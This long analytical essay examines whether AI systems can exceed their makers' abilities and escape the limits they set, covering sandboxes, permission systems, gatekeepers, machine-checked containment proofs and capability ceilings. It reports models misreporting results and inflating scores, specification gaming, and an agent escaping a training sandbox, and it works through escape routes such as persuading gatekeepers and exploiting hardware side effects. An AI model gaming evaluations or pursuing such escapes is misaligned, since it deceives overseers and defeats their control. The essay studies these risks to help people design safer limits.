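Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

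0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A model that learned to give the majority's answer would therefore be right almost 90% of the time, even though no one taught it more than an individual doctor knows. With eleven such doctors, the figure is almost 99%. But real mistakes are often not independent. If every doctor learned the same error from the same textbook, adding more doctors won't remove it.

So the relevant limit is not what the developers know but something closer to what all those people wrote, plus whatever follows from it.

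Developers also go beyond imitation. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This is Ashby's method with a far better source of candidates. A noisy vacuum tube would almost never produce a valid proof of any substantial length, but a model trained on mathematics proposes steps that a mathematician might try. I suspect better candidates explain much of why the method has recently achieved so much in research mathematics after achieving so little for decades.

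### Beyond the makers in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n* and eventually stays below *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Disproving this requires arrangements with arbitrarily large *n* in which the number of pairs exceeds *n*^(1+ε) for the same fixed ε. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

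HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, so an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would take 2⁶⁴. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

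On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

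The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows that a machine can contribute something essential that the expert working with it did not have, though it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's models worked with much less guidance. Torres cites a comparison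 in Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Then on 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers. This is a different problem from the original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. The four-dimensional conjecture said that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

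In each of these cases, the developers lacked the answer and so did everyone else.

### Where answers are cheap to check

AI did much worse in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither tested model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, on the kind of chips used for training, and no internet access.

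GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading. However, its method made training significantly slower, and the model seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which made their results look better by chance. The transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores.

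Machines may surpass their makers soonest where answers are easy to check. With Ashby's method, a machine can test more candidates when each test takes less time and computing power, so it can make up for poor guesses by making many of them. A computer can check a proof in Lean without human judgement, and a cryptographer can often check an attack on a small example. Testing a training method is harder because somebody has to train a model with it.

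Noise in the test results matters as well as the compute each test takes. If ten training runs are equally good and differ only by luck, the best of them will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a machine that simply keeps the winner learns nothing. The remedy is to repeat each test, which is practical only if a test takes little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* concerns a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which Fable set a record. The scoring averages 200 runs of each solution, which reduces the effect of luck about fourteenfold. Tests also have to measure the right thing, however little compute they take. As the title indicates, Fable also gamed the specification, meaning that it met the wording of a task without doing what people intended.

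Other engineering tasks fit the hypothesis too. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI system that improved GPU code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The new code was over 15% better than the best human versions, which anyone could measure by running it. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers but was "executed better". But in a contest to train a small language model quickly, people made some of the deepest contributions, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) that cut training time by 21%.

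Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models a total of 153 attempts at a contest of this kind, with runs lasting up to eight days. Its researchers valued the fast feedback but were not strongly convinced that methods found this way would be useful in real model training.

Work that needs human judgement to grade also seems harder for models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the same standards as people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes agents' current limits in such research to a lack of creativity and judgement.

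One problem with the hypothesis is that being able to check answers easily is not enough. A machine also needs candidates good enough to be worth testing. Computers have been able to check formal proofs for decades, but no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and checkers games were easy to score throughout the years when Samuel's program lost to masters.

The evidence is also biased in the hypothesis's favour. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. If a machine had already surpassed its makers at something nobody can grade reliably, such as giving marriage advice, we might well not know.

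The third problem comes from Epoch's training test. The human researchers also had to pay for every training run, yet they found a better method. The cost of checking therefore can't fully explain the models' worse results, and the people presumably chose better experiments or learned more from each. Owen and Bye report that models failed to match the published result even when they had memorised the paper or had its text in front of them, so some of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea rather than thinking of it.

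I would keep the hypothesis as a rough guide to the order in which machines overtake people, but not as a boundary they can't cross. Checking can also become easier, and its reliability can change. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, just in time for the Riemann proof.

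Argument A fails as a general rule. A machine can lack an ability because its makers lacked it, as Samuel's program lacked the concepts he could not define. But anyone who claims such a limit has to show what prevents the machine from gaining the ability through data, testing or calculation.

A machine that outperforms its builders can't necessarily escape the limits they set. Selection makes a machine better at whatever the test rewards. Samuel remarked that if he reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, his checkers program would get better and better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Neither version would have gained a new connection to the outside world. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already observed that a chess machine might well defeat its program's designer, and that a designer who was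 annoyed enough could easily weaken its play. The attack on HAWK is more relevant to escape, because makers may rely on cryptography to keep a system out of places where it doesn't belong. Whether a better codebreaker could cross a particular boundary depends on how that boundary is enforced.

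## The limits makers set, and what each one assumes

Makers can enforce a boundary by restricting what a system can do or by shaping what it tries to do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called these approaches *capability control* and *motivation selection*, respectively. Haider summarises both in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. Capability control should work whatever the system's motives are. Makers might, for example, withhold an internet connection or keep the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. With motivation selection, makers leave the system's abilities alone and try to give it goals it can pursue without doing harm.

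Bostrom saw problems with both isolating a system and giving it goals. A completely isolated system is not much use, and any channel that people open to benefit from it also lets it affect them. A system given a goal may pursue it in a way nobody intended. If told to maximise human happiness, for example, it might do away with living people and simulate endless happiness because that is more efficient.

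A chatbot without an email tool cannot email strangers. If it has the tool but its developers trained it not to email strangers, they hope it will not. People tend to say "it can't email strangers" in both cases, but the first limit lasts until somebody connects a tool, while the second might fail when someone makes an unusual request, even if the chatbot's tools have not changed.

### Claims with a condition attached

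Argument B, which runs from a boundary to obedience, needs the premise that what the makers built works as they intended in every situation that comes up. Nobody can check a premise that broad. It becomes easier to examine if we break it into containment assumptions, the separate things that have to be true for the limit to hold, and write them into the claim:

*The system cannot (or will not) do X, provided that A, B and C hold.*

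If B turns out to be false, we lose our reason for thinking that the system can't do X, but it won't necessarily do X. So the fact that it hasn't done X is poor evidence that B is true, just as a year without a burglary is poor evidence that a door was locked. But if the claim is correct and the system does X, at least one of A, B and C must have been false, so investigators know where to look.

The more assumptions a limit depends on, the more likely it also is that at least one will fail. Suppose a limit depends on 50 assumptions, each has a 99% chance of holding for a year, and they fail independently. The chance that at least one fails within the year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With five such assumptions, the chance is about 5%.

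Haider argues, partly from undecidable problems in mathematics, that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible. Complete control means predicting everything the system does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Even if Haider is right, a limit can still hold under conditions that makers can check, and Haider recommends imperfect safeguards with a small error rate.

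### Isolation

People who say a program is "in a sandbox" usually mean that it cannot affect anything outside, though the phrase describes only where the program is running. They are assuming that its makers know every channel between inside and outside, that the software enforcing the boundary has no serious fault, that the settings are what everyone believes they are, and that nobody carries the program's output across. The program that copied itself onto an office network was also in a sandbox, but its author had overlooked one shared folder.

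Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered much stricter isolation for an "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions (Armstrong 2013, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*). Its box might be a Faraday cage in a concrete bunker, with no moving parts under the AI's control and explosives that a person could set off. He thought simple precautions were more likely to succeed than sophisticated ones. An AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it "couldn't kick down a wall". Relying on the wall assumes only that it is solid, while relying on the lock assumes correct software, correct settings and a secure supply of keys.

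The list of channels is hard to complete because computers do things that nobody designed them to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a superintelligence on a computer stripped of its network hardware, ports, speakers and lights. He thinks it could still communicate, since security researchers have already extracted data from computers with no network connection by using signals the machines gave off unintentionally. The demonstration he cites needed a compromised device nearby to pick up the signal. So even a thorough list of the computer's parts isn't enough, and the makers also have to assume something about what other people bring into the room.

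An oracle needs at least one deliberate channel, for its answers. Armstrong suggests narrowing it, perhaps to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer would then carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so a thousand answers would carry no more than about 200 characters of plain text. A probability given to three significant figures could carry about 10 bits, but people might then need fewer follow-up questions.

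Limiting an oracle to short answers restricts how much it can communicate, but does much less to restrict what happens next, because people act on the answers. If engineers ask whether a bridge design is sound, a single false "yes" could lead them to build an unsafe bridge. Armstrong recognises that an oracle could steer human development through the content of its answers, however short they are. The limit therefore prevents harm only if people check the answers before doing anything important with them.

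He is less hopeful about restricting the information an oracle receives. An oracle could infer a great deal from the questions people ask, and its makers could not measure how much they had revealed. "It doesn't know anything about us" is therefore an especially weak assumption. Resetting the oracle after each run would block some long-term plans, as long as nobody feeds its old answers back to it.

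### Permissions and gatekeepers

Complete isolation rules out most of what companies now want from AI agents, which have to read files, run programs and spend money. Makers usually restrict these agents instead with a permission system that checks each action against a list.

Suppose an agent is allowed to make payments of up to £500. It can't spend more than £500 in total if every payment goes through the permission check, no other program with wider permissions will pay on the agent's behalf, and the limit covers total spending. Here the limit covers only each individual payment, so the agent can make ten payments of £490. The permission system works correctly, but whoever set the limit wanted to cap the total and capped each payment instead.

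Makers usually approve actions one at a time, but effects often come from several actions together. For instance, an agent may have no permission to delete files but be free to edit a list of old files, and a clean-up program deletes everything on that list every night. With only 20 permitted actions, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five, which is too many for anyone to read through.

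One remedy is a gatekeeper, a person who has to approve an action before it happens. This is a form of capability control, since the system can't act alone, but the limit now depends on the gatekeeper's motivation. The agent can't make a bad payment as long as the gatekeeper understands each request, has time to consider it, follows the rule, and is the only person who can approve it. A manager who approves 200 payments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work.

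Armstrong was particularly worried about persuasion, which Yudkowsky had tried to test in his AI-box experiment, with a person playing the AI. An oracle could appeal to a gatekeeper's greed, or to rivalries within an institution. He thought altruism would be no defence, because the oracle could offer a world without poverty or disease. He also mentioned that an AI might not need to persuade or bribe anyone if it became so important to the economy that people no longer dared turn it off, even though the gatekeeper still had the authority to do so.

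Armstrong proposes adding more layers of control to address such weaknesses. This helps a great deal if the layers depend on different things. If two limits each have a 5% chance of failing and their failures are independent, both will fail only 0.25% of the time. But if one administrator's account controls both, and the most likely failure is that somebody misuses it, the chance of both failing could be close to 5%. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of a system's safety unless somebody has also checked what the layers have in common.

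### Written rules and trained dispositions

Makers can also write rules for the system to follow. Armstrong thought that rules could be the most secure kind of motivational control, "provided the terms are clearly defined", and that defining them was the hard part.

Even a rule as simple as "stay in your box" has to be defined. To follow it, the system would need to know where it is and what its actions cause. It is also unclear whether emailing instructions to a person, who then follows them, counts as acting outside the box. Whoever writes the rule has to settle such cases or rely on the system to settle them the same way.

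Armstrong still thought this was a much smaller task than writing down good values. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would disagree about what an AI should do with power, but could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. The comparison seems right, although it doesn't make the smaller task easy.

Modern developers mostly use written rules to guide training. Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural boundaries for the company's own models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct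 To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model has to accept being shut down, and has to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). This ranking is useful because an agent could often finish its work by ignoring a restriction, and a developer who rewards only finished work will tend to train it to do so.

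But a ranking only helps when the model sees a conflict between the two things ranked. If an agent can't open a file it needs for a report, the code requires it to stop if it classes the lock as a restriction, but if it classes the lock as a technical fault, fixing it looks like part of the job and the agent never applies the ranking. So the full claim would be that the model will not put a task above human control, provided the text covers the case, the model recognises that it does, and training has made the model act accordingly. In September 2026 the code did not yet limit any model, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training. It planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

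The assumption about training is the hardest to check. According to Armstrong, teaching an AI to be safe by rewarding good behaviour is much easier than writing out a mathematical goal that would make it safe, but it is much harder to be sure what the AI has learned. The AI that kept going to the coin's old spot had looked correct throughout its training.

Armstrong suggests testing an oracle by asking it many questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking a random thousand of its answers. The testers must choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them, so that it can't behave differently on those questions. If 0.3% of its answers were false, a random sample of a thousand would include at least one false answer about 95% of the time, so finding none is fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 0.3%.

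That figure applies to the questions from which the sample came. We can infer little from it about questions that nobody knows how to check, which are presumably why people wanted the oracle. Up to 3,000 answers in a million could also still be false, and for some limits one failure is too many. Armstrong thought that tempting an AI with a forbidden prize was a useful test early in development but nearly useless for a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

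Some dispositions also have gaps that follow from their definition. Haider discusses making a system indifferent to whether people shut it down, an idea that Nate Soares and colleagues examined in 2015. Such a system has no reason to resist the off switch, but it also has no reason to use even minimal resources to keep the switch working or to make sure that any new system it builds has one. "It will accept shutdown" would be true only if someone else looks after the switch.

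### A ceiling on capability

All these limits are more reliable if the system is not very capable. A weak persuader is less likely to convince a gatekeeper, and a weak programmer is less likely to find a fault in a sandbox. Makers could therefore limit capability itself, which Bostrom called "stunting" and counted as capability control.

OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

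A ceiling restrains the developers, who have to stop building. The claim is roughly that no AI will be able to do X if X takes more ability than the ceiling allows, the measure detects that kind of ability, and every developer stops. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. If stopping hurts a developer's competitive position that much, the assumption that every developer will stop needs some support.

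The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, then

loss = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = 2^loss

For example, a model that gave one word a probability of ½ and the next a probability of ⅛ has a loss of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 bits, and a perplexity of 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and researchers often use natural logarithms, which give the same perplexity.)

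In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure. He says that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a word predicted with a probability of ⅛ takes three bits to store and a more probable word takes fewer, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step towards shared standards, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

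Loss is an attractive measure because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss has improved. But it is hard to use for a limit defined relative to human ability. By 2022, language models already predicted the next word of ordinary web text better than people did, and nobody would have called those models superintelligent. Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Pachocki's figures measure how well models predict OpenAI's own code, so a common limit would need a text that all the companies could use and none had trained on.

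Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. The measurement therefore leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach it to solve problems and write code.

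凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples of models whose loss doesn't match their capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A ceiling on capability gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable, and they could change the training method to raise the measured loss without weakening the model, with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed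 to some recent incidents.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 seems decisive against using loss alone, because loss ranks the two models in the wrong order. It is less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes as combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more relevant to escape, but they also rest on assumptions, since a test of evasion can cover only the kinds of monitoring that the testers include.

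### A program with a proof

Yudkowsky has posed a case that tests whether a mathematical proof can set a limit without any provisos. Suppose a computer runs a program that contains a superintelligence, and a machine-checked proof shows that the program never writes to a certain region of memory. The proof covers all the other software, the processor and the memory, down to the layout of the transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip). The map of that layout is accurate, and the proof uses only the standard axioms of arithmetic. Nobody outside will help the superintelligence. Could it still change what is in the forbidden region?

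The natural answer is that it could not, because even a superintelligence can't violate a valid proof. Yudkowsky's answer is that it might, and that it would not have to violate anything. The reasoning behind the natural answer has two premises:

1. On any machine that behaves according to the model of the hardware, this program never writes to the region.
2. This computer behaves according to that model.
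3. So on this computer, the program never writes to the region.

The proof conclusively establishes the first premise, but it cannot establish the second, which is about a physical object. The model treats transistors as simple switches and leaves out electrical properties that real ones have. Security researchers have shown on ordinary commercial chips that stored data can change without any program writing to it. Yudkowsky points out that a skilled human could write a program that exploits such a difference between the model and the chip, so the case doesn't depend on any special powers of superintelligence. Stray radiation also occasionally changes a stored value without any program causing it.

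The word "write" causes a further problem. In the proof, it means a particular operation of the computer, but the makers presumably cared about whether the contents of the region changed. A physical side effect could change them without the program ever writing there in the proof's sense. That would be an escape by the definition used here, because the effect the makers wanted to prevent would have happened.

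The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this weakness. Its theorem is about numbers, so hardware matters only to our confidence that the computers checked it correctly, and people can repeat the check on different machines. A containment proof relies on the hardware for as long as the system runs, and running the system again later won't undo a failure.

The proof is still useful because it rules out every error in the software, where most faults are, and leaves a much shorter list of assumptions about the hardware. Engineers can extend the model to include known physical faults, or add memory that detects and corrects changed values. The extended proof would cover more real machines, but it would still apply to a particular computer only if that computer has no relevant fault outside the new model.

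The speed of light is a different sort of limit, set by physics rather than by an AI's makers. Yudkowsky himself thinks no superintelligence could cross space much faster than light. Besides the physics, he argues that if such travel were possible, somebody would probably have filled the visible universe by now. That argument is weaker, since intelligent life may be very rare, but the physics has held up in more than a century of experiments.

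Our belief in the limit set by the speed of light also depends on an assumption, since we could be wrong about physics. But if the assumption is true, it is true everywhere, and nobody has to maintain it. An isolated computer, by contrast, may be safe one day and connected the next because a technician left a cable plugged in or a manager approved an exception.

Makers can use a natural limit as part of an imposed one. For example, they could run an AI on a computer on the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Moon to the Earth, so the AI could not respond to a question from Earth in less than about 2.6 seconds. This assumes that the computer is on the Moon and that no copy of the AI is running closer to Earth. The distance delays the AI's answers but does not block them.

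## The argument that a more capable system would get out

Argument A used the makers' limits to reassure people about the machine. People who expect an escape use the same limits to cast doubt on the cage. The makers don't know everything, so they will overlook something, and a system that knows more than they do will notice it. Spelled out, the escape argument has four premises:

1. Every complex boundary has an opening, meaning a fault, permission or oversight that could let the system cause an effect outside.
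2. A capable enough system will find the opening.
3. It can act on what it finds.
4. It has a reason to.
5. So a capable enough system will get out.

The idea that limited makers can build only a limited cage resembles argument A, which failed because people can build things that work better than their makers understand. The makers' ignorance therefore doesn't show that a particular cage has a gap, so the first premise needs other support.

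### From an opening to an escape

The best support for the first premise is that the makers have to close every opening, while the system needs only one. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024) that the surface people have to defend is infinite, but "attackers only need to find one exploit". Many openings are permissions that somebody granted on purpose, because an agent with no permissions would be useless.

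The main objection is that makers can choose a simple boundary. A chess computer that can only display moves has so few connections to the world that one person could check them all. "Infinite" is also an exaggeration, since any real computer has a finite number of parts, though those parts may combine in too many ways to check. The premise is most plausible for agents with many tools and permissions.

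The speed at which machines can test ideas supports the second premise. The Claude model that attacked HAWK took 60 hours to find a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review. But cleverness doesn't help with every search. If a password consists of 128 random bits, a system that makes a trillion guesses a second will need about five billion billion years on average to find it. The system might instead find the password written down somewhere, but such a record may not exist. Failed attempts also give the makers a chance to notice that the system is trying to escape.

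The third premise is that a system that knows a way out can take it. People tend to assume this, so the premise is easy to overlook. An agent that has worked out how to forge a signature still needs a way to send the forged message to a computer that accepts that kind of signature. In favour of the premise, modern agents already have tools, and an agent that lacks the tool it needs may be able to ask a person or another program to do the missing step.

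The fourth premise is the most disputed. Even if all four seem likely, the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 66%. At 70% each, it falls to 24%.

### A calculation with 200 possible openings

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a boundary has *n* possible openings. Each is really open with probability *q*, and the system finds and uses an open one with probability *f*. If all of these are independent, then

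chance that the system stays in = (1 − *qf*)ⁿ

| Possible openings (*n*) | Chance each is open (*q*) | Chance of finding an open one (*f*) | Stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 100% | 13% |
| 200 | 1% | 10% | 82% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 100% | 82% |

If a system's makers close each of 200 possible openings with 99% reliability, there is only a 13% chance that all of them are closed. A system that can find only a tenth of the openings left will probably still not get out. If the makers cut the number of possible openings to five, even a system that finds every opening left has a 95% chance of staying in.

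In the last row, the makers search the boundary first and close nine tenths of the openings they would otherwise have left. This helps them just as much as cutting the system's ability to a tenth. Better methods of finding openings can therefore strengthen a boundary if the makers use them before the system does.

The chance that all 200 connections are closed is 13% only if they fail independently. Suppose instead that one contractor sets them all up, and there is a 1% chance that the contractor misunderstands the instructions and leaves every one open. Each connection still has a 99% chance of being closed, but the chance that all of them are closed is now also 99%. Or suppose the makers only move faults from one connection to another, so that exactly two of the 200 are open at any time. Each connection is still closed 99% of the time, but the boundary is never secure. The chance that all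 of them are closed can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how the failures are related.

The system's chances of finding different openings are probably correlated too. If there is a 10% chance that it can find all of them and a 90% chance that it can find none, it stays in 91% of the time instead of 82%.

Two features that are harmless on their own may also form an opening when combined. Two hundred features make 19,900 pairs, and if each pair has a one in ten thousand chance of forming an opening, the chance that none does is only 14%. If the makers also change the system every month, and each change brings a new, independent risk of an opening, an 82% chance of containing the system for a month becomes a 9% chance of containing it for a year.

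### Whether the jailer has to be as intelligent as the prisoner

Caleb Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach the conclusion without counting openings at all. He sets out ten steps, which come down to these:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. To control it, people would have to limit what it can do.
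3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So if people controlled it, some human would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first step.

Rudnick concludes that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible for humans, in the same way that drawing a square circle is.

The third step is the weak one, and Rudnick himself gives a counterexample to a broader version of it, in which a fungus severely limits a more intelligent ant. The fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, infects the ant and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, then grows out of its body and spreads. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so in Bostrom's terms it works by capability control.

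Rudnick therefore claims only that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit it, and he points out that no fungus has ever limited one.

This restriction comes close to begging the question. Given the definition of a superintelligence, the restricted step means that no human can limit one, and anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the step for the same reasons. The argument could still work if the step had support of its own. Rudnick suggests that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power, but he admits he doesn't know why they would.

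He supports his argument mainly with an analogy to chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, because a fair game depends only on how well each side plays. In the real world, he argues, the only rules are the laws of physics, so a contest over control would depend only on intelligence.

But Rudnick also lists ways a person might beat AlphaZero unfairly, such as taking days over each move or getting help from a stronger computer. An AI's creators have similar advantages. They can spend months working on its limits before switching it on, use other computers to check those limits, and decide what resources the system starts with. In chess, that last advantage can be enough for a beginner who knows the standard method to checkmate AlphaZero with a king and queen against a lone king.

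Rudnick considers two further objections. Makers might give a goal to an early, less capable version of the system, which then keeps the goal as it improves itself. Or the superintelligence might agree to a limit. He replies that neither would be *significant* control, which has to come from the makers' intervention and last as long as the system does. The system could drop the goal or withdraw its consent, and even a cosmic ray might alter a stored value and change its mind.

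This reply shows that nobody could be certain the limit would last, but logical impossibility requires that the limit could not last under any circumstances. If a superintelligence happened to keep its makers' goal for its whole existence, people less intelligent than it would have limited it significantly, and the third step would be false. Also, if the possibility of a cosmic ray undoing a limit made control impossible, then even something more intelligent than a superintelligence could not control it, yet Rudnick thinks it could.

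One objection is that prisons hold many people who are cleverer than their guards, and the prisoners often outnumber the guards. Prisons work largely because the strength of a locked steel door doesn't depend on anyone's intelligence, and because guards can count the prisoners and call for help.

The comparison with human prisoners is good evidence that intelligence alone isn't enough to escape. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would surpass its human overseers by much more than a clever prisoner surpasses an average guard. Prison designers have also learned from centuries of escapes, so a fairer comparison might be with the first prison anyone built. And the police have only one person to find when a prisoner escapes, whereas an escaped AI might copy itself.

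Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety, compares a confined superintelligence to someone "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind five-year-olds", as quoted in Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* (2019). The children would leave gaps they could not see, and an adult would soon find them.

The analogy assumes that the children have to design the prison themselves. Five-year-olds could keep an adult in a bank vault if they only had to push the door shut, because the strength of the steel doesn't depend on their intelligence. They would be much worse at guarding the vault, since the adult could probably talk them into opening it.

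Tallinn's image therefore fits gatekeepers better than walls. Yudkowsky's AI-box sessions, in which he played the AI, provide a little evidence about gatekeepers. He says he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of the five sessions. In the two that Rudnick describes, the gatekeeper would have received $10 for holding out, and Yudkowsky hasn't explained how he won. We can't learn much from five sessions about how a trained guard with a strict procedure would do, but they suggest that makers should not let one person release an AI after a conversation.

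### Control that comes too late

Wiener made a separate argument that doesn't require the machine to be more intelligent than people or to want to escape. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does. But understanding it might take them longer than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism could come too late to matter. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react.

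The argument runs as follows:

1. To stop an action in time, a person has to notice it, understand it and respond before it takes effect.
2. People can't do this in less than some minimum time.
3. A machine can finish the action sooner.
4. So the person can't stop it in time, even if the off switch works perfectly.

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a second, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to read a warning and press the stop button. The agent will take 1,500 actions before the supervisor can stop it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because they can't feel where their limbs are. The supervisor has a working switch but "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

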